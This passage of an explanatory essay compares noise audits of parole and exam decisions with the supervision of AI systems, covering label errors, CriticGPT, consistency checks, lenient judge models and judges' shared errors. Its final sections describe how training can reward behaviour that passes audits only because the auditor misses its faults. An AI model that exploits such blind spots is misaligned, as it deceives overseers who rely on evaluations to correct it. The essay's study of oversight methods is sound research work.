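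With yes-or-no decisions, however, agreement can reduce accuracy. Suppose two of three parole commissioners would wrongly refuse a candidate and the third would rightly grant parole. If feedback persuades the third to follow the majority, the share of wrong decisions rises from two-thirds to all of them. When the majority is right, the same feedback corrects the one wrong decision. For a panel of three, following the majority therefore improves accuracy only if the majority is right in more than half of the cases where the commissioners disagree. That may be a safe assumption for routine cases, but not where most commissioners share a prejudice.

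Feedback from an audit can also shift the average decision. The California governor's staff review far more grants of parole than refusals, so a commissioner who wants to avoid criticism has a reason to refuse. An audit that flagged only unexpected grants would add to that pressure, and commissioners could become more consistent but also more often wrong. If flags are going to shape future decisions, they have to cover unexpected refusals as well as unexpected grants.

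Accurate information doesn't always help either. In the Chilean lending experiment, it made biased loan officers discriminate more.

An exam board could test its feedback before relying on it. It would randomly choose half its markers to receive a comparison with their colleagues, then have everyone mark a new set of scripts. Senior examiners would settle the correct marks for some of these scripts beforehand, based on errors that anyone can verify. The board could then see whether the feedback brought markers closer to the correct marks or only closer to each other. A third group could instead receive the senior examiners' explanations of particular mistakes, to test whether learning why a mark was wrong works better than learning that it was unusual.

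Courts can rarely run such a test on the length of a sentence, because nobody can establish the right length, but they can run it on parts of a decision that have a right answer, such as whether the judge applied the correct legal range or took account of time already served.

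## What the audits imply for supervising AI systems

AI developers depend on human judgements too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people rate a model's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Developers also test models against answers people have labelled correct. If those people make mistakes or disagree, the model learns their errors and the test measures its performance inaccurately.

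Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check themselves. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), a paper from OpenAI, describes the aim of scalable oversight as training models that help people evaluate other models' output. An inconsistency audit divides the work in much the same way, since a model reads everything and people review what it flags. Some researchers connect auditing institutions and supervising AI directly, by testing AI systems on bail decisions or using one method on both parole data and AI test data. Most other parallels between the two are inferences.

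### Errors in the answer key

Kahneman's noise audit also works on the labels in AI tests. In one such audit, five online workers judged whether each of 2,000 short sentences was plausible. They all agreed on 1,249 sentences but split three to two on 254, including some like "a dog plays volleyball". Pattern noise was larger than level noise, so the workers differed more over particular sentences than in how often they answered "plausible". ChatGPT matched the majority on 95% of a sample of unanimous sentences, but on only 70% of a sample of the most divided ones. The published test had a single answer for each sentence, so its users couldn't tell which of a model's answers marked wrong were on sentences that also divide people.

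Some published answers are simply wrong. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, checked two datasets that test whether models can translate English sentences into formal logic. Two reviewers found that 42.5% of 275 reference formulas in FOLIO were wrong, as were 42% of 100 in MALLS. (GPT-4 wrote the MALLS formulas, so those errors weren't originally human, but the dataset's creators had declared this part human-checked.)

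The errors hid large differences between models. Three models scored between 47.5% and 50.9% on FOLIO with the original formulas, and between 58.5% and 74.2% with the corrected ones. The models also received corrected vocabulary, which may account for part of the gain.

As models improve, bad labels account for a larger share of their apparent mistakes. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) scored 103 models on a set of images. For the five most accurate, 42% to 48% of the errors were on images that either an earlier relabelling effort or two judge models had flagged as mislabelled. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes a similar problem in tests of word meaning, where the best models now get over 90% of items right. It uses models to pick out suspicious labels and has experts decide which are wrong.

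### How many flagged labels are wrong

Hong's parole project needed such a check for its own hand-labelled data. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, which is also a chapter of Hong's dissertation, trained small language models on the labels in several datasets. For texts outside the training data, each model then estimated the probability p of the recorded label, and the researchers calculated

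loss = −log(p)

A label with a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.1, and one with a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6. Reviewers start with the labels that have the highest losses. This is the prediction-gap method for flagging parole and bail decisions, applied to labels.

The table shows how well a single model flagged wrong labels. Reviewers first check as many flagged labels as there are errors, and precision is the share of those labels that were wrong. The last column shows the share of all errors they find by checking twice as many.

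| Labels | Precision | Errors found with twice the checking |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 68% | Not measured |
| Amazon product reviews | 64% | Not measured |
| Parole hearings | 46% | 62% |
| Parts of speech in tweets, 5% wrong | 65% | 88% |
| Parts of speech in tweets, 20% wrong | 47% | 64% |

For the parole data, an "error" is a label on which a non-expert differed from an expert. Slightly more than half of the flagged parole labels were right, so changing all of them would have introduced more errors than it removed. Chong and colleagues couldn't measure what share of the errors in the two sets of reviews had been found, because that would have meant rechecking every label.

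The two rows for tweets show why shared mistakes are hard to find. In the first, the researchers added errors by using individual workers' dissenting labels, and the model's precision was 13 times the 5% expected from picking labels at random. In the second, every label was the workers' majority vote, and about 20% differed from the experts' labels. There the model's precision was only a little more than twice that of random picking.

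A model trained on the majority labels was 89% accurate when tested against labels of the same kind, but only 82% accurate by the experts' standard. It had learned some of the crowd's mistakes, so it didn't rate them as unlikely.

Later models don't need training on the labels they check. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found errors in 6% to 21% of the labels in existing datasets. When the language models were more than 95% confident that a label was wrong, they were right in over two-thirds of cases. That is better precision than Chong and colleagues got on most of their datasets, but it covers only the most confident flags.

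Brunello and colleagues used Gemma 4, an open model from Google, to direct reviewers to likely errors in the logic datasets. The model wrongly flagged only about 3% of the correct formulas in FOLIO. They report that reviewers needed to check fewer than 20% of the entries to make the dataset 90% accurate, compared with more than 76% of the entries without guidance.

Those savings can't come from better targeting alone. FOLIO started at 57.5% accuracy, so correcting a fifth of its entries would raise that to 77.5% at most. The rest has to come from formulas that the model rewrote and nobody reviewed. That may be acceptable for a dataset, but in a court it would mean letting software change decisions without review.

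### Critics for model-written answers

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to write critiques of ChatGPT's answers. To get examples with known faults, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written and describe each one. Contractors then rated critiques of the altered code without being told who or what had written them.

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, even though the contractors typically spent about fifty minutes on each example. It also reported more imaginary bugs and made more trivial complaints. When contractors could edit its critiques, they wrote more complete reviews than they did alone and made fewer false reports than the model did alone.

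The researchers then ran CriticGPT on training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person who could see the critique reviewed the answer. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received similarly poor ratings.

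So about three-quarters of the problems CriticGPT reported did not lead to a much lower rating. The comparison with 6% is also hard to interpret, because CriticGPT may have picked out worse answers, and its critiques may have influenced the reviewers, either by pointing out real faults or by persuading them of false ones. The researchers could have separated these effects by having other people review the same answers without the critiques.

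### Checking answers that nobody can verify

Reviewers can confirm a bug or a bad label once someone points it out. But there may be nobody who can check a forecast about 2040 or a computer's evaluation of a chess position too hard for human players. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed testing AI systems for contradictions in these cases. When questions are related in a known way, their correct answers must be too. For example, a team can't be more likely to win a tournament than to get through its first round.

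A consistency check has three steps.

1. Find a rule that the correct answers must obey, whatever they are.
2. Ask the system a set of questions to which the rule applies.
3. Look for answers that break the rule.

Fluri and colleagues' first example was Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than people. Rotating or mirroring a board doesn't change who is winning if there are no pawns and castling isn't possible. They tested 200,000 random positions of this kind, and in 0.6% of them Leela's score changed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). A search designed to find failures found up to nine times as many large discrepancies as random sampling did.

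Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, for bail decisions on 1,560 real suspects. They gave it ten altered versions of each suspect's record, either clearly better or clearly worse, with other details unchanged. For 78 suspects, or 5%, the model refused bail on the original record but changed that decision when the record was worse. This rate was much lower than in their tests of forecasts, and they think this is probably because each file contained only a handful of facts.

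If a worse record should never help a suspect get bail, each of these contradictions shows that at least one decision was wrong, but not which one. Fischman makes the same argument about judges who give opposite answers. The 78 contradictions therefore mean that at least 78 of about 17,000 decisions, or 0.5%, were wrong, and the true number could be far higher.

A failed check doesn't show inconsistency if the rule being tested doesn't apply. In a rewording test, for instance, the new wording has to keep every relevant fact, and some of the rewrites in Priest's study of consumer complaints did not.

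Passing a consistency check is much weaker evidence than failing one. A model that refused everyone bail would pass. A system may also pass because the auditor didn't test the changes that would expose its inconsistency. Fluri and colleagues had an older language model predict human rights violations from the facts of European court cases. Rewording a random fact rarely changed the prediction, but rewording the fact the model weighted most heavily reversed half of its predictions of no violation.

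Improving one kind of consistency doesn't necessarily improve others. GPT-4 gave strongly contradictory probabilities for an event and its opposite in 10.9% of pairs. When Fluri and colleagues told it to work out the opposite question first and answer both together, that rate fell to 2.9%. But strong contradictions between its answers to reworded versions of a question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

These checks are easier to run on a model than on a parole board, because a commissioner would notice hearing the same case eleven times, while a model that starts a new session each time has no memory of the earlier versions. But if one model makes all of an institution's decisions, the auditor has no other decision-makers to compare it with. Level noise disappears, and any consistent mistake by the model affects every similar case.

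Later research applied consistency checks to judge models, which evaluate other models' answers. According to *FairJudge*, these models can contradict themselves when they score answers one at a time and then compare them in pairs. *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence* tested how judge models interpret rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. For 20 of 56 rules, the judges disagreed with each other in more than half of the scenarios.

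*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) works out which error rates are logically possible given how the judges answered. For example, if two judges disagree on 30% of yes-or-no questions, at least one of them must be wrong 15% of the time or more.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* that a judge model can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. A check that compares only verdicts would miss this.

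### One rule among 57

*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, November 2026) found that judge models apply a rule more leniently when it appears in a long list. The study used a simplified version of 57 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. Six judge models evaluated 500 conversations between people and AI systems, checking each conversation against one rule at a time and also against all 57 together.

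In one conversation, an AI system told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged this as a violation when given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but flagged no violations when given all 57 rules together.

The six models each gave significantly different verdicts in the two settings on between 65% and 79% of the rules, and nearly all the differences were towards leniency. Many of the largest differences were on rules about style, such as "Be warm", but all six models were also less likely to find a violation of a safety rule against pursuing goals other than those the AI system was given.

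The models judged individual rules differently when the other rules were present. The problem wasn't in how they combined their findings, because when they had to give a verdict on every rule before an overall one, the overall verdict nearly always matched the individual verdicts.

Liao and colleagues count a conversation as inconsistent if the overall verdict differs from the most severe of the separate verdicts. This happened in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules and 40% to 80% with all 57. Some of that increase could be due to chance. If a judge wrongly reports a violation in 1% of single-rule checks, it will make at least one false report in 2% of conversations with two rules and 44% with 57. The rule-by-rule comparison avoids this problem because it compares how often each rule is judged broken in the two settings, so it is better evidence that the models become more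 lenient.

Neither setting is always right, whether the judge model is given one rule or all of them. Lawyers also read a rule in light of the rules around it. In one example from Liao and colleagues, an AI system urged someone who felt "a bit buzzed" to take over driving from someone much drunker. A judge model flagged this advice as a possible violation when given only the rule against encouraging illegal behaviour, but classified it as encouraging safety when given all the rules. Reasonable people could disagree about which verdict is correct.

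The researchers tried three fixes:

- **Prompting.** Making the judge go through every rule reduced inconsistency for three models but increased it for two others, including Claude Haiku 5.5.
- **Training.** They trained Gemma 4 to make its overall verdicts match its separate ones, which cut inconsistency from 70.9% to 37.5% of new conversations. They note that training the separate verdicts to match the overall ones would be equally valid, so the improvement doesn't show that the verdicts became more accurate.
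- **Rewriting the rules.** An automated process revised the rules to make them less ambiguous, and both of the best versions stated which rules take priority. These versions made 17.8% and 21.4% of conversations consistent, while 4% became inconsistent.

Liao and colleagues conclude that people who write rules for AI systems should state how those rules interact and measure whether judge models follow them. Their results may also matter for audits of institutions, though this is an inference. Voboril's loan-file prototype checked each rule separately and tended to flag too much. Giving the model the bank's whole policy at once might reduce false alarms but might also make it overlook real violations. A bank could test both methods on files that experts have already checked.

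### When the auditor makes the same mistakes

A language model that audits human markers can catch errors that people tend to overlook. It has less of an advantage when it audits another language model, because the two may have learned the same mistakes.

This can distort scores in both directions. Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models' answers without an answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and underrated more accurate ones. Suppose a judge would get 80 of 100 questions right and a stronger model gets 90. On 12 questions, only the stronger model is right, and the judge marks it wrong. On another 8, both give the same wrong answer, and the judge marks it right. The judge scores the stronger model at 86, only 4 points too low, even though it has graded 20 of the 100 answers incorrectly. This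 situation arises in scalable oversight whenever the supervised system is more capable than its judge.

Shared errors limit how much information extra judge models add, just as they do in a poll of audit models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judge models. Even at that fairly low correlation, the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

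In up to 28% of the researchers' comparisons between two AI systems, one system seemed significantly better only if they ignored the judges' shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an even smaller benefit from combining judges on three language tests. Its nine judges came from seven model families but were worth about two independent votes, and the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member.

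Using a different kind of software may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models such as Jev, which Priest also tested, and found that the two kinds of judge tended to make the same errors. As in the résumé study, some of these shared errors may be due to wrong or debatable human labels.

Shared errors also affect attempts to repair a test. Chong and colleagues warn that if one model helps to clean a test's labels, the cleaned test may favour similar models. A developer that uses its own model for this could make its next model look better than it is.

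Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes judges share. Kim and colleagues advise calibrating each pairing of judge and model against known answers. But according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation systems either treat a judge model's verdicts as correct or apply rough corrections. Trusted examples are also hardest to get for the tasks where scalable oversight matters most, because nobody can verify the answers. Developers may have to calibrate judges on easier tasks and assume the results carry over.

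### Systems that adapt and people who can't keep up

A parole commissioner who wants to avoid flags can copy the typical decision. Training can unintentionally have a similar effect on an AI system. If developers reward a model for passing audits, training reinforces any behaviour that passes, including behaviour that passes only because the auditor misses its faults. McAleese and colleagues warn that training a model strongly to satisfy flawed human evaluation could produce dangerous behaviour. They add that critic models may remove some human biases from the training data but introduce new, consistent ones.

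For the same reason, a consistency check becomes less informative once developers train on it. After Liao and colleagues trained Gemma to answer consistently, its greater consistency on new conversations showed that the training had worked, but didn't show that the model understood the rules better. Developers could reserve some checks for testing. GPT-4's results suggest why this would help, since its answers improved on one check and got worse on another. But if developers keep changing a model until it passes the reserved checks, those become training targets too.

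People still have to decide which flags are right, and they can be unreliable too. Chong and colleagues repeated an earlier study in which online workers checked flagged labels on Amazon reviews. Some of the original workers had spent too little time on the text to have read it properly. Agreement between workers, measured by kappa, was 0.01, barely better than chance. It rose to 0.56 after the researchers restricted who could take part, raised pay, and added a qualifying test and hidden questions with known answers.

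These precautions work for film and product reviews, which most people can judge. Few people can check a long proof or a large program, and each check takes much longer. If a critic's precision stays at 24%, an expert has to examine about four reports to find one serious problem. A better critic would reduce that number, but the expert would still need to read some unflagged work to find out what it misses.
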